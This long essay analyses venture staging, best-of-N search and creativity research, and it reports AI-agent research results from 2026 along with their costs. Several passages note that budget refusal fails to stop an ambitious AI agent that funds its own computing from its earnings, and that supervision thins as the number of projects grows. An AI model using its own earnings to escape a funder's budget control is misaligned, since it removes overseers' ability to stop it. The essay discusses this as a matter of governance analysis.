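Researchers have also used machine learning to check investors' choices in the United States and France. Jang and Kaplan discuss two such studies, one by Davenport and one by Lyonnet and Stern. In both, the researchers conclude that venture capitalists give too much weight to the people who run a startup, which is consistent with the Chicago firm's scores. Davenport also concludes that many venture-backed companies were predictably bad investments.

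Jang and Kaplan point out a weakness in each study. Lyonnet and Stern could not tell which companies the investors had considered. Davenport took company profiles from PitchBook, which describes companies as they are now, not as they were when investors had to decide. Such a profile can reveal the outcome, for instance by listing a well-known executive who joined only once the company was growing fast.

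Language models are even more exposed to this problem, because their training text includes years of news about which startups succeeded. If a model rates the young Google highly, the rating may reflect what that text says about Google's later success. Removing the names only partly helps, because a description of two Stanford students with a new way of ranking web pages still identifies Google. The cleanest test is to record a model's predictions about young startups and wait for the results, but that takes years, and newer models will have replaced the tested one by then.

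Because successes are rare, accuracy is also a misleading way to judge a model. About 3% of the unscored companies in the Chicago data raised $25 million, so a model that predicted failure every time would be right 97% of the time but useless to an investor. Precision, the share of a model's picks that succeed, is more informative. If a model identified 60% of the future successes and wrongly selected 5% of the other companies, its precision would be about 27%, nine times the base rate and twice the Chicago firm's 13%. An investor would still need to back eight of its picks for a 90% chance of at least one success.

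Precision counts a $1 billion company and a $100 billion company as one success each. A model trained to maximise it could learn to favour companies that are good in every respect, as a majority vote does, and miss flawed companies with a single extraordinary strength. A better test would weight each pick by its return multiple, but a handful of companies would then determine the result, so it would take thousands of predictions to tell a skilled model from a lucky one.

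Even a skilled model could do harm if every investor relied on it. Google found backers in 1999 because Sequoia and another venture firm, Kleiner Perkins, saw something that Bessemer did not. If all three had followed the same model, and it had scored Google low because there were already enough search engines, Google might have found no money.

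## How does venture capital limit its losses?

Investors can't reliably tell which startups will become outliers, but they can limit what they lose on the rest. Their main method is staging, which means paying for a project in steps and deciding after each one whether to continue.

### The right to stop

Kerr and colleagues illustrate the value of staging with a hypothetical project that costs $110 to bring to market. It has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. The average payoff is $100, so an investor who has to pay the whole cost at once would lose $10 on average and should turn the project down.

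Now suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. A bad result would lower it to zero. The test doesn't change the project's overall chance of success, which is still 10% × 10% = 1%. But it lets the investor spend the $110 only after a good result, when the project is worth 10% of the $10,000 payoff minus the $110 cost, or $890. Before the test, that opportunity is worth 10% × $890 = $89, so the test is worth running if it costs less than $89.

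All of this gain comes from the right to stop. If the investor had to finish the project whatever the test showed, the average result would be

10% × $890 − 90% × $110 = −$10,

which is the same loss as before, with the cost of the test on top. Stopping saves $110 in nine cases out of ten, or $99 on average, and so turns a loss of $10 into a gain of $89.

If the test costs $50, an investor with 100 such projects pays $5,000 for tests and $1,100 to finish the ten that pass. On average, one of the ten succeeds and returns $10,000. Finishing all 100 without testing would cost $11,000 and return the same $10,000.

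The test has to be informative as well as cheap. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) point out in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* that a test is worth nothing if the chance of success is the same whatever the result. Many real tests are only partly informative. If one project in ten still passed, but the test missed half of the eventual successes, a project that passed would have only a 5% chance of success and the test would be worth $39.

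Staging also depends on leaving the payoff uncapped. If the investor could collect no more than $1,000 from a success, a project that had passed the test would be worth $100 on average, and nobody would pay $110 to finish it.

### Milestones, control and deadlines

Venture investors tie each round of funding to a milestone, such as proof that the technology works or that customers will buy the product. They try to provide enough money to settle the most important doubt before deciding whether to invest more. Investors can't lose more than the amount they invested, and preferred shares often reduce the loss further. If the company does well, holders of convertible preferred shares can exchange them for ordinary shares and take part in the gains.

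Investors also negotiate rights that let them replace a chief executive who is doing badly, or push the company into a different line of business, between rounds. They seem to use these rights often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite two studies in which many successful venture-backed companies ended up with a chief executive who wasn't a founder.

The fund also has a deadline, usually about ten years, after which the managers must return the money, so they can't wait indefinitely for a struggling company to recover. The deadline can also distort their decisions. Kerr and colleagues cite evidence that some firms take companies public too early so that they have a success to show before raising their next fund. The startup itself doesn't have this deadline and can carry on for decades under other owners.

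Stopping a project is harder than calculating when to stop. In a large corporation, the managers in charge may fear for their careers if the project closes, and the parent company can always find a little more money. Venture firms often bring a new investor into each round so that an outsider judges the company afresh. Some of the best firms are among those that abandon projects most often. Kerr and colleagues also describe a model in which organisations that can't bring themselves to stop projects choose safer ones to begin with. Being able to stop easily therefore lets a funder try more unusual ideas.

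American census data are consistent with this. Of the companies that received venture money between 1986 and 1997, 75% had closed by 2007, compared with 66% of similar companies without it. Yet the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as the whole group had at the start, while survivors in the comparison group employed only two thirds of its original number. Staging isn't the only reason for the difference, because venture firms also choose promising companies and help them to grow.

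### When tests became cheaper

In 2006 Amazon began renting out data storage and computing power. Until then, an internet startup had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) used this change to study how investors respond when early tests become cheaper, in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*. They followed 8,961 startups that received their first venture funding between 2002 and 2010, and compared sectors that could use rented computers, such as software and online retail, with sectors that gained little from them, such as semiconductors and drugs.

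First funding rounds in the sectors that benefited from renting servers shrank by about 20% relative to those in other sectors. Companies that survived for three years or more still raised as much in total as before. Renting made it cheaper to find out whether a company would work, but not to run a large one. The file-storage company Dropbox rented servers from Amazon until 2015, then moved to its own because they cost less at that scale.

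A simple formula shows why cheaper tests change which startups get money. Let X be the cost of the first round, Y the cost of the second, V the value of a success and p the chance of success for a startup that passes the first stage. An investor who will stop after bad news should fund any startup whose chance of passing is at least

X / (p · V − Y).

Suppose the second round costs $10 million and gives a 40% chance of a company worth $100 million. If the first round costs $4 million, the startup needs at least a 13.3% chance of reaching the second round for the investment to break even. If the first round costs $2 million, 6.7% is enough. A cheaper first round therefore lets investors fund startups that are more likely to fail but would be just as valuable if they succeeded.

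Investors did make more of these bets. In the sectors that benefited, the number of startups receiving a first round rose from about 375 a year to more than 700, without a matching rise in follow-on investments. The founders were younger and less likely to have started a company before. More of the companies failed, but those that raised a second round gained 15–20% more in value between rounds than the comparison would predict. That suggests the new startups were long shots rather than simply worse companies, because good news about a long shot changes its value more. A startup with a 20% chance of passing the first stage becomes five times as valuable when it passes, while one with a 10% chance becomes ten times as valuable.

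Ewens and colleagues tested whether the financial crisis or the arrival of iPhone apps could explain the pattern by leaving out 2009 and companies connected with mobile apps, and the pattern remained. They can't rule out every other change that affected the same sectors after 2005, but an alternative would have to explain smaller first rounds, more failures and bigger gains among survivors together.

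The investors also supervised each startup less. The chance that any of them took a board seat in the first round fell by 14%, and by 21% among investors who had been active before 2006. Partners have limited time, so backing twice as many companies leaves less of it for each. The founders who received the least guidance were often those with the least experience, which may help explain why accelerators spread in the same years. A funder of many small AI projects could face the same trade-off, limiting each project's budget more tightly but leaving people less time to supervise what it does.

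Technologies that are slow or expensive to test gained less from cloud computing. A new way of producing renewable energy may need a full-scale plant before anyone knows whether it is profitable, and cancer therapies take many years to prove. Venture firms invested heavily in solar power and biofuels for a short time, then largely gave up on energy production in favour of energy software. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that when money is scarce, investors move to whatever is cheap to test, even if society needs something else more. Between 2002 and 2010, first funding rounds in the sectors that gained little from cloud computing rose from about 350 a year to 450, but their share of all first rounds fell from roughly 48% to 39%.

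Biotechnology and clean energy are both slow and expensive to develop, but biotechnology attracts far more venture money because a biotech startup can sell its results at a milestone, while clean energy has no comparable market. If early experiments raise a drug's chance of becoming a blockbuster from 0.1% to 5%, a pharmaceutical company may buy it. The buyer can check the science, and a patent protects the invention.

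A better test can also open a field to venture investors. A test reactor for a new nuclear design can cost $4 billion, but the startup TerraPower could first simulate its design on supercomputers. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's version of the worked example, with a $1 billion payoff, cutting the cost of the test from $8.9 million to $5.5 million raises the most an investor could afford to spend on the second stage from $11 million to $45 million.

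### A limited stake in an unlimited venture

Venture capital limits the investor's stake but not the startup's ambition. This is the main objection to using it as evidence that bounded AI agents can produce outliers. Investors don't tell a startup to stop at a thousand customers. Kerr and colleagues write that once a company passes its early tests, venture firms pursue it aggressively with ever larger sums. The firms may also close a company that could have survived as a modest business.

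The limits on investors' losses encourage them to pass up modest successes for a chance at much larger ones. Suppose a company could sell itself today for $30 million, or carry on with a 10% chance of being worth $500 million and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. Carrying on is worth $50 million on average. A fund with dozens of companies will want to take the chance, while a founder with only one company may well prefer to sell. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, complained in February 2026 that investors had come to dismiss good software companies that were growing fivefold, because others were growing far faster (Latent Space's *Bitter Lessons in Venture vs Growth*).

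An AI agent with a small budget and an open-ended goal would be in the same position as a startup. Its budget would limit the funder's losses, but not what the agent tried to achieve or how much it harmed other people.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that an ambitious startup can do little without money. Startups have to go back to investors at regular intervals, and investors can refuse each time. This constrains most startups, since most fail or stay small, but it works less well in three situations.

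Investors can stop a company by refusing it more money, but three things weaken this control. During a boom, a company that one investor turns down can easily find another. Kerr and colleagues report that companies first funded in booms fail most often, although the successful ones reach higher values. A company can also raise larger sums less often, which protects it if funding dries up but gives its investors fewer chances to stop. Finally, a company whose sales cover its costs doesn't need outside money to continue, so its investors can no longer stop it by withholding funds, though they may still have votes on the board.

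The reply is therefore weakest for the outlier, the company that could do the most good or harm. It would also be weak for an AI agent that could spend its own earnings on computing. Refusing to renew the agent's budget would stop it only if the funder controlled those earnings.

### The very large rounds of 2026

Investors have recently put most of their money into a few huge rounds. Rounds of $100 million or more made up 87.5% of American venture investment in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026). Five companies received $195.6 billion in the first quarter (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026), about 73% of the total. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the self-driving car company Waymo and the data company Databricks. Venture firms' own fundraising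 is nearly as concentrated. Garfinkle reports that funds of more than $1 billion raised almost 72% of the money in roughly the first half of the year.

An investor who funds projects in stages can still spend most of the money on a few of them. Suppose an investor tests 100 projects at $1 million each, stops funding 90, and spends another $45 million on each of the ten that pass. Those ten second rounds take 82% of the money. The less the tests cost relative to the later growth funding, the larger the share that goes to the companies that pass.

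Investors depart from staged funding when they commit a large sum before a test. Casado's colleague Sarah Wang told Latent Space that some AI companies need the resources of a mature company from their first day, and that computing typically takes about 80% of a round. Some raise this money before they have any revenue. Unless the money arrives in instalments, their investors have given up much of the right to stop funding them.

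Partners at Andreessen Horowitz think investors have good reason to spend so much. David George, who runs the firm's investments in more mature companies, said on a podcast in September 2026 that for the first time in his career, capital put into a company directly compounds its advantage (recounted by 董 in *顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑”*). Too much money used to ruin software startups, George said, because they hired a thousand people and couldn't coordinate them. An AI company can instead buy computing power to improve its model. Casado told Latent Space that the better model then brings in revenue, which helps the company raise an even larger round, until it can outspend all the businesses that build on its models combined.

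If they are right, the case for small first bets is weaker in this industry. The worked example treats a project's prospects as already fixed, so money only buys information about them. In George's account, money improves the prospects, so an investor who waits for proof may be withholding the money the project needs to produce it.

a16z has a strong interest in this view. George's team has backed OpenAI, SpaceX and Databricks (20VC's *a16z's David George on How $BN Funds Can 5×*, 2025), and the firm has published an argument for bigger venture firms, *The Case for Scaling Venture*. When the podcast turned to how much investors should put into private companies, George admitted to being very biased. Some of the partners' own evidence also counts against this view. Wang noted that if the AI market were winner-takes-all, Google DeepMind would be first at everything, yet the much smaller ElevenLabs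 led in audio.

Casado also argued that the concentration is temporary. An AI company's revenue may exceed the cost of training its last model, but the company loses money once it also pays to train the next one. Models go out of date quickly, so the company has to keep raising money, which Casado called "borrowing against the future". If investors refuse a round, rivals can catch up and the market may fragment again. On this account, the largest AI companies are still subject to staging, with each new model as a milestone. Investors had not refused by the middle of the year. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May.

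Later figures are mixed. Huxiu, citing the data firm Crunchbase, reports that no AI laboratory raised a giant round in the third quarter, but that a record 27 companies each raised $1 billion or more and together took about a third of the money. Small bets also seem to be growing in number in the United States. Garfinkle reports a PitchBook estimate that more than 7,000 startups would receive their first funding in 2026. That compares with 4,154 in 2025 and 5,722 in 2021, the highest annual count since at least 2015 in PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*.

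AI companies still took a record 82.7% of American venture money in the first three quarters, and the number of deals worldwide fell by 23% (Dominguez, 2026, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*). Kyle Stanford, who directs PitchBook's research on American venture capital, expects the largest funds to keep or extend their lead because they can outbid everyone else.

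The venture figures will probably become less lopsided in 2027. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed on the stock market in June and Anthropic followed in November, so money they raise from now on won't count as venture capital. Funding would still be concentrated, but outside the venture figures. Venture investors would also lose one of the checks that staging provides, because a listed company can sell new shares to any willing buyer instead of returning to them for money.

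## Do breakthroughs come from more attempts or more ambitious ones?

A funder with a fixed budget can pay for many modest attempts or a few ambitious ones. Staging makes projects cheaper to start, but the funder still has to choose between the two. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) argue in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* that the quality of a group's best idea depends on how many ideas the group has, their average quality, how much that quality varies, and how well the group can tell which idea is best.

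### The best of N attempts

Let S(x) be the chance that a single attempt exceeds x. If N attempts are independent, the chance that none of them exceeds x is

(1 − S(x))^N.

The best attempt therefore tends to fall near the level that we expect just one attempt to exceed, where N · S(x) = 1. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves that as N grows, N times the chance of beating the current best follows the same pattern for any continuous distribution. Solving N · S(x) = 1 then shows how fast the best result grows:

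- Under a power law, it grows like N^(1/*a*).
- Under an exponential distribution, whose tail shrinks by the same factor with each added unit, it grows like the natural logarithm of N.
- Under a bell curve, it grows only like the square root of that logarithm.

| Attempts | Bell curve, average best (standard deviations above the mean) | Exponential, average best (multiples of the mean) | Power law with *a* = 1.3, average best (multiples of the minimum) | Power law with *a* = 1.3, median best |
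|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 23 | 8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 136 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 801 | 269 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 4,710 | 1,580 |

The columns use different units, so only their growth is comparable. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises the average best result by about half under the bell curve, nearly doubles it under the exponential, and multiplies it by 35 under the power law. Under the power law, the average best result is about three times the median best, because a few searches find something enormous.

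If outcomes follow a lognormal, the best one grows with the number of attempts much as it would under a power law at first, then more slowly. For a lognormal with the same spread as the simulated startups after ten years, going from 10 attempts to 100 multiplies the median best outcome by about 7. The next tenfold increase multiplies it by 4.4 and the one after that by 3.4, whereas under the power law every tenfold increase multiplies it by 5.9.

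New records become rarer at the same rate whatever the distribution. After 100 attempts, the next one has about a 1% chance of being the best so far. The distributions differ in how much a new record improves on the old one. Under a bell curve, an attempt that beats a record of 2.5 standard deviations above the mean does so by about a third of a standard deviation on average. Under an exponential, the average margin equals the distribution's mean, however high the record is. Under a power law with *a* = 1.3, the new record is typically 1.7 times the old one and on average 4.3 times. Persisting after a long run of disappointments therefore makes much more sense when the tail is heavy.

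### When a wider spread beats more attempts

If outcomes follow a bell curve, the expected best is the mean plus the number in the table times the standard deviation. Doubling the standard deviation raises the expected best of 100 attempts from 2.5 to 5.0 original standard deviations above the mean. Matching that with more attempts alone would take about two million.

A wider spread can make up for a lower average. If a riskier approach widens the spread by 10%, it improves the best of 100 attempts as long as it lowers the average by less than 0.25 standard deviations. With ten attempts, the limit is 0.15. With only one attempt, the wider spread does not help. A wider spread therefore helps most when a funder makes many attempts and can discard the failures.

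Inventors face this choice when they decide which technologies to combine. Lee Fleming's research on American patents found that inventions using unfamiliar components and combinations were less useful on average but varied more in usefulness, with both failures and breakthroughs among them. New combinations of known technologies have become more common, rising from half of American patents in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades, according to research by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas that Jones cites.

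The number of attempts matters more under a power law than under a bell curve. Suppose an ambitious attempt costs ten times as much as a modest one, so the same budget funds either ten ambitious attempts or 100 modest ones. Under a bell curve, the ambitious attempts would be worth the extra cost if they had twice the spread. The best of the ten would average 3.1 of the modest attempts' standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of the 100 modest ones. Under a power law with *a* = 1.3, doubling every payoff improves the best result only as much as making about 2.5 times as many attempts, so the ambitious attempts' payoffs would have to be nearly six times as large to justify the cost.

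In general, if an ambitious attempt costs c times as much, its payoffs must be more than

c^(1/*a*)

times as large for it to yield a better best result. At *a* = 1.3 this is less than c, so if payoffs grow in proportion to cost, a few large attempts find a better best result than many small ones. At *a* = 0.9, an attempt that costs ten times as much needs payoffs about 13 times as large, and many small attempts win.

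The formula applies when only the best result is useful, as when a company chooses one design for a product. An investor who owns shares in every success collects the total payoff, so if the mean payoff is finite, an attempt that costs ten times as much needs payoffs ten times as large on average to be equally worthwhile.

Ambition can also make the tail heavier. Lowering *a* from 1.3 to 1.1 doubles the median best of 100 attempts and nearly quadruples the median best of 10,000, so a heavier tail makes extra attempts more valuable.

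### How many attempts to pay for

*An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* (Dahan and Mendelson, 2001) applies extreme value theory to companies that test several product designs at once and develop the most profitable. Each extra test costs money and improves the best result by less than the one before. A company should therefore keep adding tests until the next one would cost more than the improvement it is likely to bring.

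The best number of tests depends heavily on the shape of the tail. If profits follow an exponential distribution, it is roughly the average profit per design divided by the cost of a test. With an average profit of $1 million and a cost of $50,000, that is 20 tests. If the cost falls by half, the company should run 40 tests, and its total spending stays at $1 million. Under a power law with *a* = 1.3, halving the cost multiplies the best number of tests by 20, so total spending should rise tenfold.

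Under the power law, the testing budget that maximises expected profit is 1/*a* of the expected best result, or 77% at *a* = 1.3. Spending this much would be very risky for a company, because the median best result is only about a third of the expected one. The company would make a profit only about one time in five and would rely on an occasional huge success to cover its losses.

Drug companies seem to be more cautious than such models imply they should be. *Structuring the New Product Development Pipeline* (2002) uses the cost of development, the chance that a drug survives it and the expected profit to calculate how many drugs a company should develop in parallel. In the cases studied, companies developed fewer than that and so spent too little on research. They may have been reluctant to accept a plan that loses money in most years.

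### An experiment with students' ideas

Girotra and colleagues tested the value of having more ideas in an experiment with 44 university students trained in generating them. The students worked in groups of four to invent either sports equipment or dormitory-room products for students. Every student did the task twice, with 30 minutes each time, once working with a group throughout and once working alone for ten minutes before joining a group for twenty. The groups produced 443 ideas.

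A panel of 41 business students scored the ideas' commercial value from 1 to 10, with at least 20 scores for each idea. Another 88 students rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

| Result | Alone first | Together throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28 | 12 |
| Average commercial value | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Average commercial value of the five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Average commercial value of the five ideas the group chose | 4.63 | 4.77 |

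Working alone first improved the five best ideas by 0.85 points but the average idea by only 0.27. The researchers found no clear difference in how much the ideas varied in quality, so most of the extra improvement in the best ideas probably came from having more ideas. Some of it may be rating error, because a larger pool gives the panel more chances to overrate an idea. But the gap was about as large in the buyers' scores, which averaged ratings from at least twice as many people, so rating error is unlikely to explain most of it.

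The groups then wasted much of this advantage when choosing among their ideas. The five ideas they picked as their best had about the same commercial value as their average idea, and the correlation between a group's ranking of its ideas and the panel's scores was below 0.2. Groups whose members had started alone did choose better ideas than the other groups, by the buyers' scores, but the gap was much smaller than the gap between the best ideas each had produced. Extra attempts are of little use to a funder who can't recognise the best result, unless the market or a reliable test later reveals it.

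Students who worked together throughout produced more ideas that resembled the previous one, but those ideas were no better than the others, and by one measure they were worse. This is evidence against the argument that brainstorming helps people improve on one another's suggestions. The buyers' scores also varied less when ideas followed closely from one another. Attempts that imitate each other are partly repeats, so 28 similar ideas may offer only as much variety as a dozen independent ones.

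The experiment covered only 22 group sessions on simple products. Half an hour is too short to show whether a difficult idea would have improved with months of work.

### Patience and tolerance of failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied ambitious research over whole careers by comparing biologists with two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, supports particular scientists for years at a time, lets them choose their projects and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically reviews projects sooner, expects results specified in advance and is less forgiving at renewal.

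HHMI picks outstanding scientists, so simply comparing them with NIH-funded scientists would mostly measure how well HHMI chooses. The researchers used each scientist's earlier record to estimate their chance of selection, and gave more weight to NIH-funded scientists who resembled the HHMI investigators. They then compared how the two groups' work changed after the HHMI appointments.

The HHMI investigators published about 40% more papers than the comparison predicted, and about twice as many papers in the most-cited 1%. Writing more papers of the same kind would have raised their number of top-cited papers by only about 40%, so each paper's chance of reaching the top 1% must also have risen by about 40%. The investigators also moved into new lines of research.

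The scientists HHMI funded also had more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work. Publishing more would explain some of the extra flops, but they are still evidence against the idea that HHMI merely chose people whose work was about to improve across the board.

The matching adjusts only for what appears in a scientist's record, so it can't rule out that the HHMI panel also knew about promising unpublished results. HHMI funding is also generous, and its name attracts good students and perhaps extra citations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of patience. It covers only elite scientists, and the same freedom might do less for people with fewer good ideas.

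Manso had already developed a theory of why exploration needs tolerance of early failure. Suppose a researcher works for two periods and has a familiar method that succeeds half the time in each. A new method has a 35% chance of being sound, in which case it always works, and otherwise it never does. A researcher who always uses the familiar method can expect 1 success. One who starts with the new method, and goes back to the familiar one if it fails, can expect

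0.35 + (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5) = 1.025 successes.

The funder therefore gains slightly if the researcher explores. But if the funder dismisses anyone who fails in the first period, the explorer can expect 0.70 successes (0.35 + 0.35) and the cautious researcher 0.75 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). A researcher whose pay depends on successes will then choose the familiar method.

Tolerance for early failure alone would also protect researchers who do nothing, since they fail early too. Manso's solution combines it with large rewards for later success. HHMI comes close to this by forgiving early failures but not renewing everyone's appointment. An HHMI appointment is a bet with a limited budget and term but a very broad scope.

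Large rewards also have drawbacks. In *Motivating Organizational Search*, Baumann and Stieglitz simulated a company whose employees decide how hard to search for ideas and whose managers have the resources to carry out only a few. Higher rewards made employees search harder and produced more good ideas than the company could use. The unused ideas competed with new ones, which discouraged further searching, and outstanding ideas remained scarce. Higher rewards worked better in small companies and for ideas that took a long time to develop. In the simulation, managers can see exactly how good each idea is, so real companies would probably waste more of the extra ideas.

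### Teams and lone inventors

In *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, Singh and Fleming (2010) used citations to measure the success of patents. They found that inventors who worked alone were more likely to produce very poor inventions and less likely to produce breakthroughs. The result for breakthroughs contradicts the popular image of the lone genius, which suggests that people who work alone produce more failures but also more breakthroughs.

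They attribute the two effects to different causes. Colleagues reject weak ideas before anyone patents them, which removes the worst results. Colleagues also bring different knowledge, which allows more combinations and improves the best results. An average would not separate these effects. If teams only rejected the worst half of their ideas, their average would rise sharply, but their best idea would be no better.

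Other fields may differ. Girotra and colleagues cite a study of comic books in which Taylor and Greve measured success by the price collectors pay and found that lone creators' work varied less in quality than that of teams.

The patent results also compare breakthroughs per patent, not per hour of work. Suppose a four-person team has a 10% chance of a breakthrough with each patent and a lone inventor has a 5% chance. If four lone inventors each finish a patent in the time the team takes to finish one, they can expect 0.2 breakthroughs in total and the team 0.1. Many brainstorming studies pool the work of people who worked alone and compare it with a team's output, but patent records don't show how much time each inventor spent.

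Teams also lose their advantage on some kinds of work. *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* (Chan, Mihm and Sosa, 2020) compared American patents on how products work with patents on how they look. According to Goizueta Business School's *Innovation*, it covered more than a million patents filed between 1985 and 2009 and counted the most-cited 5% in each product class as breakthroughs. Lone inventors were less likely than teams to achieve breakthroughs in how a product works, but just as likely to achieve them in how it looks.

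Chan and colleagues attribute this to how easily people can divide the work. One engineer can improve a car's brakes while another improves its engine, but several designers can't easily divide up the design of a bottle. When the researchers looked only at technical inventions, lone inventors again did relatively better on those that were hard to divide, because teams had to spend more effort on coordination. Lone inventors also benefited more than teams from past collaborations, in some cases enough to outperform teams on these hard-to-divide inventions.

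### Projects that cannot be divided

Some results require a long series of steps, each dependent on the one before. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success. The whole series works only about 11% of the time. If every failure sends the project back to the beginning, finishing it takes about 42 attempted steps on average. If people can save each completed step and repeat only the one that failed, it takes an average of 12.5.

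Limiting the length of each attempt could make success impossible. If every attempt had to start from the beginning and stop after nine steps, none would succeed, no matter how many we made. With 900 steps in total, we could expect about 22 successes if each attempt could run to the end, and 72 if it could also save its progress.

The minimum size of an attempt is a stronger argument against small, separate attempts than any argument from the tail exponent. The best-of-N formulas only trade off the budget for each attempt against the number of attempts. Here, any budget spent on an attempt below the minimum size is wasted.

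The argument applies only if nobody can hand over unfinished work. A mathematician can publish a lemma, a minor result that helps to prove a larger one, and someone else can use it years later. A long project can then be split into a series of short, limited ones. Handing over work is harder when the useful knowledge is mostly in one person's head, or when nobody can tell until the end whether the early steps were right. In the second case, staging doesn't help much either.

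An unnoticed early mistake can be worse than a visible failure. If the third step is flawed but looks sound and is saved, every later attempt will build on the flaw. Dividing a long project into steps therefore requires reliable checks as well as good records.

### Searching through combinations

Jones argues that the number of attempts also matters because inventors often combine existing things, and there are many possible combinations to try. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. If each of N ingredients can be included or left out, there are 2^N possible combinations. Twenty ingredients allow about a million combinations and forty allow about a trillion, though most will be useless.

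Samuel Kortum's earlier work had suggested that steady economic growth required the quality of ideas to follow a power law. In Kortum's model, the number of ideas people try grows at a constant percentage rate, and the economy uses the best one. If the distribution of quality had a thin tail, as an exponential distribution does, the best idea would improve too slowly to sustain a constant growth rate.

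Jones shows that a thin-tailed distribution of recipe quality is enough for steady growth if people search through combinations of ingredients. N ingredients can form 2^N recipes, and the quality of the best one grows like the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to N. Doubling the number of ingredients from 20 to 40 therefore roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe, and if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does that quality. Under a power law with *a* = 1.3, the same doubling would make the best recipe more than 40,000 times as good.

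In Kortum's model, a constant number of valuable ideas each year is enough for steady growth, because each one is a large improvement. In Jones's combinatorial model, each idea is a smaller improvement, so the number has to keep growing. Jones finds that annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially, which supports the combinatorial model. But changes in patent law and in the pressure on academics to publish also affect these counts, so the counts are imperfect evidence about the quality of ideas.

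If Jones is right, the quality of ideas could have a thin tail even though the money they earn has a heavy one. Patent citations have a much thinner tail than patent profits, and a slightly better product can take most of a large market.

The model also depends on researchers being able to evaluate a huge number of recipes. With 30 ingredients, adding one more doubles the number of possible recipes, which creates about a billion new ones to assess. Jones treats each recipe's quality as an independent draw, but recipes that share most of their ingredients probably resemble one another, so an inventor can skip many of them and also learns less from each new trial. Creating a new ingredient may take a long project that can't be split up, but many small attempts can then search the recipes it makes possible.

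## What has research by AI agents shown so far?

AI agents let a funder run many attempts at once, and in 2026 they answered questions that people had failed to answer for decades. For some of this work, the laboratories have reported how many agents they used, how long the search took and who decided what to look for.

### The main results of 2026

In September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents working together proved in 88 hours that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Another OpenAI model took 17 more hours to put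 the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write, across all the problems they tried. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that this many tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. The agents used about 130 billion of the tokens on Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million at that price.

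Anthropic's search for new enzymes was much smaller. The company asked its AI model, Claude, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours, over 949 sessions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent people 19 reports. One report described an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. Beside the gene was a long run of repeated DNA that resembled part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

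Anthropic had already published two attacks on cryptographic methods in July. The first was on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. One researcher working with a team of Claude agents found a serious weakness in it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected computation needed to recover a key by a factor of 67 million, from 2^64 to 2^38. The second attack was on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its kind and also cost about $100,000.

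The AES work used about a billion output tokens, so its cost works out to roughly $100 per million tokens. At that price, the 215.6 million tokens in the enzyme search would have cost about $20,000, though that search used a newer model, which may have been priced differently.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Lean's maintainers certified the proof the next day.

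| Result | Agents | Time | Cost | Goal | Human direction during the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours | millions of dollars | one named problem, after a wider start | staff moved agents between problems and pooled their findings |
| Enzyme system | 949 sessions | 21.5 hours | perhaps $20,000 | anything new in one enzyme family | none until the reports arrived |
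| HAWK | several | 60 hours | about $100,000 | a better attack on HAWK | occasional advice on managing the project |
| Seven-round AES | – | about a week | about $100,000 | a better attack on AES | three substantive prompts |
| Riemann hypothesis | – | – | – | one named problem | Alpöge guided the approach until near the end |

### How the agents divided the work

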